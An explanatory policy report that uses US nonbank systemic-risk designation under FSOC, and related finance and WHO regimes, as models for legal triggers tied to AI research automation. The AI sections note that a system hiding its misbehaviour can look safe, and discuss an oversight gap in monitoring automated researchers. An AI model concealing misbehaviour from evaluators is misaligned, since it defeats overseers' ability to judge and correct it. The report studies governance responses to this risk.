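# Systemic-importance designation in finance and public health as models for AI research automation triggers

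## What a designation regime does, and what AI research automation is

Under a designation regime, officials decide whether a named company, model or event meets a legal standard, and if it does, extra duties or powers take effect. Financial regulators use such regimes to single out firms whose failure could damage the wider economy. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses one to declare international health emergencies. Legislators have begun to write similar provisions into AI law. AI systems now do a growing part of AI development, so some policy researchers want certain duties to start once that automation reaches a given point.

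The designation is the official decision. The trigger is the condition that starts the obligation or power, and indicators are the measured quantities used as evidence of that condition. Suppose a law puts a factory under special inspection once the authorities find that it endangers a river. The designation is the finding that names the factory, the trigger is danger to the river, and the indicators are chemical readings from the water.

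### Why legislators reserve some duties

Some protective measures are too burdensome to impose on everyone or to keep up all the time. Independent audits take money and staff that a start-up may not have, and travel restrictions during an outbreak reduce trade and tourism. A trigger limits such measures to the companies or periods where the danger seems to justify them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats this as a matter of keeping burden in proportion to risk. One of its examples is the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping. Another is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

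Four regimes in finance and public health work on a much larger scale. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a nonbank company, such as an insurer, if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then supervises the company, which becomes known as a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI.

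International regulators score the world's largest banks every year to identify global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. A G-SIB must hold more capital than other banks, meaning it must fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first.

National authorities require banks to hold extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, when credit grows too fast, and they release the buffer when losses arrive. The best-known indicator for the buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend.

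The WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations, the binding treaty rules on reporting outbreaks. The declaration alerts governments and comes with temporary recommendations on matters such as surveillance and travel.

### The five working parts

These regimes differ, but they share five parts that a regime for AI would also need: what is designated, which indicators are used, who decides and with how much discretion, how the decision can be contested, and how the designation ends.

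A regime may designate a company, an activity, a model or an event. FSOC designates companies, the WHO declares an event to be an emergency, and the countercyclical buffer depends on credit conditions across a whole country. The choice determines who has duties and what the regime leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues warn against using general features of a company, such as its headcount, to decide which AI developers a law covers. Developers of influential models can be small, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, while a headcount rule could cover a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A duty that attaches to a finished model starts only when the model exists, so it may not cover what the developer's systems did during the research.

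Indicators stand in for a danger that nobody can measure directly. Bommasani and colleagues define the simplest kind of threshold as one that compares a single quantity with a single value, with more scrutiny for those above the value. Risk usually rises gradually, so two nearly identical companies can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues also name several practical properties of a usable indicator. One is how early it can be measured. A developer can estimate the computing power for a training run beforehand, but can learn a model's effect on the public only after release. Experts must also agree on how to measure the quantity, and outsiders must be able to check it. Checking has already been a problem under an earlier AI policy in New York, where companies judged for themselves whether the policy covered them and many concluded that it did not.

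A single official or a committee may decide whether to designate a company, or a formula may leave them almost nothing to decide. The more judgment the law leaves to the official or committee, the more the remaining parts of the regime matter, because a company has stronger grounds to complain about a judgment than about a calculation.

A designation can be contested before it is made, through a hearing, or afterwards, through a request for reconsideration or a lawsuit. This guards against mistakes but causes delay, which is more harmful when the danger moves quickly.

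A designation may end on a fixed date, after a periodic review, when the indicators fall, or when a company changes enough to leave the category. If there is no way out, duties can continue after the reason for them is gone, but making it too easy to leave encourages companies to restructure on paper to escape those duties. The indicators also become outdated, so Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to provide for changing the metric as well as the threshold.

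### Formulas, judgment and two kinds of error

Designers of triggers have long argued about how much discretion to give the decision-maker. A school deciding whether to close for snow could use any of three common approaches. Under a bright-line rule, the school closes whenever more than 20 centimetres fall overnight. Under pure discretion, the head teacher closes it whenever she thinks the journey is unsafe. Under guided discretion, which combines the two, she starts from the 20-centimetre threshold but may depart from it if she gives her reasons.

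The bright-line rule is easy to apply, and parents can predict the result from the weather forecast, but it doesn't account for ice, which can be more dangerous than snow. A head with pure discretion can consider ice, the state of the buses and anything else she knows about. But she also hears from parents who need to be at work, and nobody can easily show that she decided wrongly. Guided discretion limits both problems if the head publishes her reasons and someone reads them. Otherwise she can drift into always following the formula or always departing from it.

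Every version can produce a false alarm, in which the trigger fires without the danger, as when the school closes and the roads turn out to be clear. It can also produce a missed alarm, in which the danger is present but the trigger does not fire. Lowering the threshold to 10 centimetres produces fewer missed alarms but more false ones, and only a better indicator or better judgment can reduce both.

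Where to set the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed alarm and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Acting risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and waiting risks *pM*, so acting is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed alarm would do nine times as much harm as a false one, officials should act whenever the probability of a real threat is above 10 percent. The formula leaves out a good deal, including the chance to wait and learn more, but it separates disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about how harmful each error would be, which people often confuse. Two officials may agree on the evidence and still want different thresholds because one fears a catastrophe and the other needless economic damage.

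### What AI research automation covers

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as a sequence. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and assembling data. They then run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that someone has to watch for failures, and analyze the results, which inform the next round of ideas.

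AI systems can enter this sequence at any point and to any degree. A company may use a model only to suggest hypotheses, or it may in principle hand the entire sequence to teams of AI systems. Progress has been uneven. Coding agents are widely used, and in limited tests AI systems have predicted better than human experts which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI systems can handle problems that arise during large training runs.

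AI research automation is a broader term than recursive self-improvement, which is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones. Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and expected it to lead to an "intelligence explosion". A company could automate nearly all its coding without setting off such a loop, for example because it lacked the computing power to test all the ideas its systems produced. So the extent of automation and its effect on the speed of progress are separate quantities, and an indicator of one may be a poor guide to the other.

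### Why some want duties tied to automation

The main fear is that AI capabilities will advance faster than people can supervise them. Automated researchers could work around the clock, in as many copies as the available computers can run. Chan and colleagues argue that if this sped up AI progress, dangerous capabilities might arrive before the defences against them. Safety research might not speed up as much, because its results are harder to measure. For example, a system that hides its misbehaviour can look safe. Governments and courts would still need years to understand a new technology and respond to it.

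Supervision inside the companies could suffer too. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by giving reviewers far more code and many more decisions to check, while leaving fewer people who know the systems well enough to notice an error. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave long records of their work, companies can monitor them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept, and AI tools can help with the checking. Chan and colleagues leave the net effect open and want companies to start measuring it.

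Employees of the leading AI companies drew wider attention to the matter with a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on its reception the following day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools that governments and companies would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over its own development.

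The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that this was a request for the means to slow down, not a call to use them yet. That distinction helped bring together people who agree on little else. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary published the day after the letter, collected their remarks. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that a coordinated change of pace may be needed and would take preparation. Leo Gao of OpenAI considered a coordinated slowdown necessary for survival. The commentary also quotes a critic from outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that the wording played down the danger. None of this settles when anyone should use the tools, who would decide, or on what evidence, all of which a trigger has to specify.

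### Whether automation has sped up AI progress

Sceptics object that the acceleration this argument relies on has not been shown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that itself favours preparing thresholds, examined the claims behind the statement and found empirical support for the advance of automation, but only limited evidence that automation was speeding up AI in general. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper growth trend than their predecessors, but independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP says that even full automation might only sustain the existing trend. Training data could run short, or skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

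Tests of AI systems as independent researchers give the sceptics some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to find a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of its gains, though this result is early and involves a single technique. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a 2026 essay, argues more broadly that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. According to the essay, data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts suggest.

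The strongest evidence on the other side came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, though with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Critics cited in the essay observed that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing faster still, which could also explain the acceleration. The finding makes it hard to argue that nothing has changed at Anthropic, but it covers only one company and one kind of task, and outsiders cannot check how much of the change automation caused.

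The dispute matters for the design of a trigger whichever side is right. Duties tied to the extent of automation could begin while AI progresses no faster than before, which would be a false alarm if the danger is acceleration. Duties tied to acceleration would avoid that error, but they could start only after the speed-up had begun, and officials would depend on the companies for much of the evidence.

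## How the US stability council designates a nonbank company

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law, in 2010 after a crisis in which supervision came too late. Distress at certain nonbank companies had helped freeze financial markets, and many of those companies had no supervisor responsible for the whole firm. Section 113 lets FSOC place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision while it is still healthy, so the council has to judge a danger that has not yet appeared.

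### Which companies are eligible

Section 113 applies to companies whose business is mostly financial, which the U.S. Code defines as having at least 85 percent of revenues or assets tied to financial activities, including those of subsidiaries. A life insurer or a consumer lender would normally qualify, but a carmaker with a large loan business might not. Bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, fall outside section 113 because the Federal Reserve already supervises them. Congress also exempted registered stock exchanges, clearing agencies and several kinds of derivatives platform. Foreign companies are eligible, though FSOC looks mainly at their US business.

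A company near the 85 percent line could try to escape designation by adding some non-financial business, so Congress gave FSOC an anti-evasion power. If a company has organized itself to avoid the law, the council can put only its financial activities under supervision. To do this, the council must find that those activities "would" threaten financial stability, whereas an ordinary designation requires only that the company "could" threaten it. The council must also report its reasons to Congress.

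### The two grounds and the ten factors

Section 113, in the U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), contains two alternative grounds for designation. FSOC may find that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. Or it may find that the company's nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of activities could do so, even if the company is healthy. For example, a profitable company could do great damage by withdrawing a service that a market depends on and few others provide.

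Because the test uses the word "could," neither ground requires FSOC to find that the company is likely to fail. On the distress ground, the council can assume that the company is in distress and consider how that would affect everyone else.

Congress listed ten factors that FSOC must consider. Three are the company's leverage (how much it relies on borrowed money), its off-balance-sheet exposures, and its liabilities, including short-term funding. Two more are its financial assets and whether it owns them or manages them for clients. FSOC must also consider the company's dealings with other large financial firms, the mix and scale of its activities, and how closely other agencies already regulate it. The other two are how much households, businesses and local governments depend on the company for credit, and how much low-income, minority or underserved communities do. Congress also included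 "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate."

The list doesn't assign weights to the factors FSOC must examine or set a level at which leverage or size becomes too great. Congress also left "threat to the financial stability of the United States" undefined, and most of the later disagreement has been about that phrase.

### The vote, the hearing and the way out

FSOC's ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, the heads of the Federal Reserve and seven other federal financial agencies, and an independent member with insurance expertise. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, who can therefore block it alone. With no vacancies, two-thirds means seven votes, so any four members can also block a designation. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Council determinations regarding nonbank financial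 companies*, requires this majority in two votes, one to propose the designation and one to make it final. Members cannot delegate either vote to staff.

After the first vote, the council sends the company a written notice that explains its reasons. The company has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which the council must schedule within another 30 days. The company may submit written evidence, but the council decides whether to hear oral argument. The council has up to 60 days after the hearing to announce its final decision, so the whole process can take 120 days. If the company does not ask for a hearing, the council must decide within ten days of the deadline for requesting one. Before making a final decision, the council must also consult the company's main regulator, if there is one.

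In an emergency, the council can waive or change these steps by the same two-thirds vote. It must tell the company within 24 hours. The company can still object afterward by requesting a hearing within ten days of being told, and the council must hold the hearing within 15 days of the request.

A designated company can sue within 30 days of the final decision. The court can review only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which means it examines FSOC's reasoning and cannot substitute its own view of the risk. It must either dismiss the case or order FSOC to rescind the designation.

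FSOC must review every designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets the standard. Rescinding takes the same two-thirds vote, including the Treasury Secretary's support. A divided council therefore cannot designate a new company or rescind an existing designation, which stays in place unless a court intervenes.

### What designation requires of a company

The U.S. Code requires the company to register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days. The Federal Reserve then sets the company's prudential standards, which are rules meant to keep a firm solvent and able to pay its debts. FSOC can recommend standards such as capital and liquidity requirements, limits on leverage and short-term debt, and a resolution plan that explains how the company could fail without wider damage. It can also recommend more public disclosure and limits on the company's exposure to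 any one borrower or partner.

The Federal Reserve can enforce these standards much as it would against a bank holding company. If a designated company also has non-financial businesses, the U.S. Code allows the Federal Reserve to require it to move its financial activities into a separate holding company.

FSOC either designates a company or does not, but the standards that follow can vary by degree. Congress told FSOC to ensure, as far as possible, that small differences between companies do not lead to sharp differences in the standards it recommends. The Federal Reserve sets each company's standards only after FSOC has designated it. This allows the standards to fit the company, but when the council votes, neither it nor the company knows exactly how burdensome they will be.

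### The 2012 screen

*Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012) first explained how the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) would choose companies to designate. The guidance set out three stages. In Stage 1, the council applied a numerical screen, and a company moved on to Stage 2 if it had at least $50 billion in total assets and met at least one of five other measures.

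Two of the five measures concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The first was the amount of credit default swaps that other investors held on the company, which pay out if the company defaults. The second was what the company owed on its own derivatives. The third was its total debt. The fourth was leverage, the ratio of assets to shareholders' equity. At 15 to 1, a fall of about 7 percent in the value of the assets wipes out the equity. The fifth was debt due within a year as a share of assets, since lenders can refuse to renew such debt just when the company needs it.

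Alder Life, an invented life insurer, has $70 billion in assets. Of that, $8 billion is in separate accounts, which insurers keep for particular policyholders. The guidance excluded these accounts from the two ratios, so Alder's ratios use the remaining $62 billion. The company has $5 billion in equity and $18 billion in debt, $5 billion of which is due within a year. In the spring, its treasurer replaces $2 billion of long-term bonds with cheaper nine-month notes.

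| Measure | Threshold | Alder Life in March | Alder Life in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets (required) | $50 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Credit default swaps on the company | $30 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Total debt | $20 billion | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Assets to equity | 15 to 1 | 12.4 to 1 | 12.4 to 1 |
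| Short-term debt to assets | 10 percent | 8.1 percent | 11.3 percent |

In March, Alder meets the size threshold but none of the other five, so it does not move to Stage 2. In June, its short-term debt ratio is above 10 percent, so it does. A rival with $49 billion in assets and leverage of 25 to 1 would not move to Stage 2, because it is below the size threshold, even though it might well be more fragile than Alder.

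FSOC knew about this problem. It kept the right to review any company it thought might be a threat, even one below the thresholds, partly because it lacked the data to apply the screen to every company. Hedge funds and private equity firms, for instance, were only about to start filing regular reports with regulators. Some commenters on the draft complained that this power would create uncertainty. Others wanted FSOC to give reasons whenever it reviewed a company below the thresholds, but it promised to do so only after proposing a designation.

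Setting the thresholds also involved judgment. The council looked at how groups of banks and nonbank companies were distributed on each measure, and tested whether the screen would have caught companies that got into trouble in 2007 and 2008. It considered weighting the measures or tailoring them to each industry, but chose uniform numbers because companies could calculate them for themselves. It decided not to raise the dollar thresholds automatically with inflation, and planned to review them at least every five years. Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule*, a law firm's memo to clients, reports the council's estimate that fewer than 50 companies met the screen.

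### Two stages of analysis

The screen only selected companies for Stage 2, in which FSOC assessed their risk using public information and data that regulators already held. FSOC grouped the statutory factors into six categories. It used size, interconnectedness and substitutability (whether others could take over the company's services) to judge how much damage a company's distress might do, and leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. FSOC set no numerical thresholds for substitutability or existing regulation because it thought that these needed a closer look at each company.

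For Alder, the council might start with the new nine-month notes. If money market funds had bought most of them, trouble at Alder could cause losses at funds that many people treat like bank accounts. Analysts would also examine how fast policyholders could cash in their policies, and whether Alder would have to sell bonds at low prices to pay them. The case for designation would be weaker if other insurers could readily take on Alder's customers and regulators already supervised the whole group well.

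In Stage 3, FSOC collected information directly from the company, which had at least 30 days to submit its own evidence. The notice that opened this stage did not include FSOC's reasons, because the council thought it premature to give them before it had proposed anything. A company could therefore spend months answering questions without knowing which part of its business had caused concern.

The 2012 design gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) loosely guided discretion. A formula determined which companies FSOC would normally examine, but did not directly determine which ones it would designate. FSOC wrote that it did not believe the decision could "be reduced to a formula". Under this guidance, it designated four companies, including the insurer MetLife, which challenged its designation in court.

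### Four versions of the guidance

FSOC replaced its 2012 guidance in 2019 and again in 2023. In March 2026 it proposed a third replacement, which would bring back most of the 2019 version. The table compares the four versions on the points where they differ most.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company or activity first | Focus on companies | Activity first | No fixed order | Activity first |
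| Cost-benefit test | Refused | Required | Dropped | Required |
| Likelihood of distress | No separate test, though three categories covered vulnerability | Assessed | Dropped | Assessed |
| Chance to fix the risk before designation | No set step | Early talks with the company | Early talks with the company | FSOC identifies fixes and generally expects them within 180 days |

The activities-based approach is the largest change. Suppose dozens of investment funds let customers withdraw money daily while holding assets that take weeks to sell. FSOC could designate the biggest fund, or it could ask the securities regulator to change the rules for all of them. Under the 2019 guidance, which the council adopted unanimously according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020), FSOC would ask the regulators to act first. It expected to consider designating a company only in rare cases, such as when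 the dangerous activity lay outside every regulator's authority.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2026) proposes the same order. The council would first watch markets for risky products and practices, asking what might set off a crisis, how losses would spread, and whether they could seriously damage the economy. It would then work with the responsible agencies. A new procedure would let it notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask for a detailed plan by a set date. If the agency's response was inadequate, the council could publish a formal recommendation, but the agency would not have to follow it.

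In 2012 the council refused to apply a cost-benefit test because Congress had not listed costs among the factors for designation. The 2019 guidance allowed designation only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. The 2023 version removed this condition. The 2026 proposal would restore it and count costs to the wider economy as well as to the company. It would also add obstacles to economic growth to the list of vulnerabilities in the financial system, so burdensome regulation could count as a risk to stability.

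Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would also assess how likely a company is to get into distress, assuming a weak economy and stress across the financial industry. The council would use this assessment to judge how much good a designation could do, but would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely.

The 180-day step is new. After its preliminary review, FSOC would tell the company or its regulators how they could remove the risk. Alder, for example, might avoid designation by replacing its nine-month notes with long-term bonds. Earlier versions left more of this to informal talks.

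Public comment on the proposal closed on 14 May 2026. The proposal was apparently not in force on 24 August, because the guidance still differed from it in a copy checked that day by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. It is unconfirmed whether FSOC has finalized the proposal since then.

### The case for a high bar

The councils of 2019 and 2026, both under President Trump, wanted designation to be a last resort. They mainly argued that many risks are not specific to one company. If FSOC puts one large lender under tougher rules, its rivals can take over the risky business, which moves the risk without reducing it. The designated company also has higher costs than competitors in the same business. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) note that the 2012 guidance had already raised such concerns about competition because it focused on individual firms.

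The other main argument concerns the cost of designation. A designated company pays for more supervision and may have to hold more capital or more assets that it can sell quickly. If it lends less as a result, borrowers may also be worse off, particularly in a market with few lenders. The 2026 council wants to impose these costs only where the potential harm is greatest, and it points out that regulators have milder tools for other cases.

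A review may also stigmatize a company, because investors may take news of it as a warning. The 2026 council hopes that early fixes would reduce such overreactions. The size of the stigma is uncertain, however, because the council also notes in its proposal that a company might get better credit ratings or cheaper funding once it had met the stricter standards. The council plans to keep the names of companies under review confidential, although a company may disclose its own review.

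Insurers and asset managers have argued for restraint since the start. In 2012, insurers told FSOC that they used little leverage or short-term debt and that customers could easily replace their products. Asset managers argued that they were unlikely to threaten the financial system. These companies had an obvious interest in avoiding designation, but their point about differences between industries has some merit, since a single screen for all of them may not suit any of them well.

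### The case for a low bar

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), issued under President Biden, removed extra steps that the 2019 approach had required before designation. The council's reason was that designation is useful only if it comes before a crisis, and it argued that the 2019 approach would make it wait for other regulators to act before it could consider a company. Under the 2023 guidance, the council could still work through those regulators, and expected to handle most risks that way, but it no longer had to try that first.

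The 2023 council also considered the cost-benefit test unworkable, because nobody can predict financial crises well enough. Suppose that a hypothetical company's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion, and that designation would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chance of failure is 1 percent a year, designation prevents an expected loss of $5 billion a year and passes the test. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it prevents only $500 million and fails. The decision depends on a small probability that analysts could easily get wrong by a factor of ten.

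Supporters of the test can reply that leaving out the estimate does not remove the uncertainty, because officials who designate a company still assume that the benefits are large enough. A written analysis at least lets others check that assumption. The 2026 council would give ranges where it could and explain why it could not quantify the rest. This would improve the council's reasoning but also give a company more to challenge in court.

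Stigma is a concern on this side of the argument too. In 2023, the council warned that estimating how likely a company was to fail could start a run, in which creditors and customers all pull out their money at once. A high estimate would be most dangerous for a company that was already weak.

Delay is the hardest problem for the high bar for designation, and the 2026 council accepts that its approach may slow the response to some threats. The 180 days for fixes and the 120 days for the hearing add up to about ten months, not counting the detailed study between them or any earlier attempt to work through other regulators. FSOC would keep its emergency power, but that power only shortens the hearing procedure. A company that is already losing its funding cannot easily raise the extra capital that supervision is meant to ensure. Activity-based rules avoid this problem if regulators write them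 in time. If they don't, the high bar makes FSOC more likely to miss a real threat.

### One statute, several thresholds

The essentials of section 113 have not changed. PolicyRisk's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies*, which summarizes the law as of April 2026, gives the same voting requirement and hearing deadlines as the 2011 text. But FSOC has changed the level of danger that justifies designation several times, which it could do because Congress had never defined a "threat" to financial stability.

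The 2019 guidance defined a threat to financial stability as one that could do "severe damage" to the broader economy, a higher threshold than in 2012. In 2023 the council called that definition too restrictive for a body meant to respond to emerging threats, and replaced it with conditions that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The 2026 proposal would restore the "severe damage" threshold. If FSOC expected Alder's failure to cut lending for a year and cause a mild recession, it might designate Alder under the 2023 definition but not under the proposed one, even though neither Alder's balance sheet nor the law had changed.

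Sullivan & Cromwell observe that the guidance has changed along with the administration. This is unsurprising because no designation can pass without the vote of the Treasury Secretary, who serves the President. A Secretary who opposes designation can block it under any guidance. The guidance matters more when the Secretary favours designation. It is not binding, but the council must give a reasoned explanation for any departure from it, and a company could use a weak explanation to challenge its designation in court. If a new council inherits guidance that makes designation difficult, it therefore has good reason to rewrite the guidance before designating any company.

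Rewriting this guidance takes months, and FSOC committed in 2019 to ask for public comment before changing it. The 2023 revision went from proposal to adoption in just over six months and took effect more than two months later. A company that expects an election to change the council may find it worthwhile to draw out its review.

Flexible guidance lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council update its measures without waiting for an act of Congress. In 2012, the council expected to do this as better data arrived on hedge funds and derivatives. But later revisions have mostly removed and restored the same few steps. The officials behind them disagreed about how harmful each kind of error would be, and better data alone would not settle that. The council lists the uncertainty from another change of approach among the costs of its 2026 proposal.

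## How companies challenged or left designation

FSOC designated four nonbank companies in 2013 and 2014: the insurers American International Group (AIG), Prudential Financial and MetLife, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric (GE). By October 2018, none of them was still designated. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), which covers the whole designation record, mentions no public sign that the council has started the process for any other company since 2014.

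| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | 8 July 2013 | 28 June 2016 | Unanimous council vote, after the company had halved its assets |
| AIG | 8 July 2013 | 29 September 2017 | Council vote, 6 to 3 |
| Prudential | September 2013 | 16 October 2018 | Unanimous council vote |
| MetLife | 18 December 2014 | 30 March 2016 | Court order |

The council relied on the distress ground in section 113 to designate GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. It mainly feared that a company's distress would spread in two ways. Firms that had lent to the company or traded with it could lose money, which the council called the exposure channel. The company might also have to sell assets so fast that prices fell for other holders, which the council called the asset liquidation channel.

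### GE Capital's restructuring

GE Capital relied heavily on commercial paper, short-term debt that companies sell to investors and keep replacing as it falls due. In 2012 it was the largest issuer in the US market, with $43 billion outstanding (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2016). Money market funds held much of this paper. If GE Capital had defaulted, some funds might have been unable to repay their investors in full, and a run on the funds could have cut off a source of funding for large banks too. GE Capital was also a major lender, and its US customers included 57 million consumers.

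In April 2015, GE announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. Counting sales that began in 2013, the company shed about $272 billion of assets. The largest part was Synchrony, a consumer finance business with $87 billion in assets, which became independent.

| | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
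| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| Highly liquid assets | $57 billion | $77 billion |
| Loans to consumers | $72 billion | $4 billion |

The change in funding probably mattered more than the change in size. In 2012, GE Capital's cash and other highly liquid assets would have covered less than 60 percent of its short-term funding. By 2016, they covered it more than five times over, so a loss of confidence was much less likely to force a fire sale. No money market fund held the company's commercial paper at the end of 2015.

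In March 2016, GE Capital became the first designated company to apply for release from designation, according to American Banker's *GE Capital Asks Regulators to Rescind SIFI Label*. The council approved the request unanimously three months later, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

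GE Capital's case is the best evidence that the regime can work. The Financial Stability Oversight Council had explained what made the company dangerous, GE Capital changed those things, and the council removed the designation. The Federal Reserve helped by postponing some of its new requirements until January 2018, which gave GE Capital time to shrink before it had to meet them. The Bipartisan Policy Center called this a kind of "suspended designation".

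It is harder to show that designation caused the restructuring. GE gave four reasons: the market had changed for large finance companies that depend on wholesale funding, earlier deals suggested that some assets would be worth more to other owners, conditions for selling were good, and GE wanted its financial arm to serve its industrial businesses. Designation is not among them, although the first could include the cost of regulation. GE Capital's chief executive, Keith Sherin, did describe reducing the company's "risk profile" as part of the plan. Designation probably added to the pressure, but how much is unknown.

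Some of the risk also moved elsewhere. Other firms now owned the loans, and GE had taken over or guaranteed nearly all of GE Capital's debt, so creditors depended on GE instead. GE Capital could still draw on a $42 billion credit line from GE, which had its own credit lines with 44 financial institutions. The council acknowledged that trouble could reach those institutions indirectly, but thought serious damage was much less likely.

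Releasing GE Capital also required judgment, because its $265 billion in assets and more than $100 billion in long-term debt were still far above the size and debt thresholds in the 2012 screen. If those thresholds alone had determined designation, the company would have remained under supervision despite cutting its short-term funding by 86 percent.

### AIG and Prudential

AIG received a $182 billion federal bailout in the financial crisis, and the council voted unanimously to designate it in 2013. Four years later, under a new administration, the council voted six to three to release the company. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) reports that the Treasury Secretary, the council's insurance expert, and the heads of the Federal Reserve and three other agencies voted for release. The heads of the deposit insurance, consumer protection and housing finance agencies voted against it.

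Six votes to release AIG, one of the country's largest insurers, from designation would normally have been one short of the required two-thirds. But Jay Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had recused himself. The minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council show that its chair, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, decided not to count a recused member as a voting member. That left nine voting members, so six votes were enough. Richard Cordray, the director of the consumer protection agency, objected that only six of the council's ten members had supported the release. Fox Business' *Regulators Disagreed Sharply on Freeing AIG of Federal Oversight* reported that regulators disputed whether the vote was legal.

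The members also disagreed about how much of a threat AIG still posed. In remarks reported in Business Insurance's *Competitive impact, financial market stability debated in AIG SIFI designation* (2017), one dissenter argued that AIG was still so large, complex and interconnected that its failure would be very hard to manage. Keith Noreika, the acting head of the national bank regulator, answered that AIG had long ago stopped being a serious threat to the financial system. In *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake*, Gelzinis (2017) accepted that AIG was much smaller and simpler than at the height of the crisis, but argued that it had not fundamentally changed since the council designated it in 2013. That comparison is more relevant because the council had already taken the earlier shrinkage into account when it designated AIG.

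At least one member of the Financial Stability Oversight Council objected to designation itself, writing that singling out companies in a competitive industry does not work and welcoming "getting out of that line of business" (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2017). Under section 113, the council must release a company when it no longer meets the standard for designation, and a member's opinion of designation in general has no bearing on whether a company meets it. The objection may be a good argument for changing the law.

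Prudential's release divided the council less but was harder to explain. Banking and Finance Law Daily (2018) reports that the council had worried about losses to Prudential's creditors and investors, and about the effect on asset prices if the company had to sell assets quickly. Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Label on Prudential* (2018) reports that Mnuchin, in announcing the release, cited a detailed analysis that found no significant risk that the company could threaten financial stability. The American Action Forum, a think tank, noted that the council did not admit that the designation had been a mistake.

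Yet Prudential's total assets had grown since 2013. A company can become safer as it grows, for example by relying on more stable funding, so this doesn't prove that the council was wrong. But the public cannot check the council's reasoning. The Congressional Research Service found that much of the evidence in the 66-page explanation was either redacted or supported the opposite conclusion. In *The Last SIFI*, Kress called the release unwise and illegal.

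A council member who had opposed AIG's release supported Prudential's, but with a reservation. In the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Prudential Financial Inc Member Views*, this member pointed out that the council had examined only what would happen if Prudential were in distress, and not whether its size or activities could be a threat while it was healthy, which is the other ground for designation in section 113.

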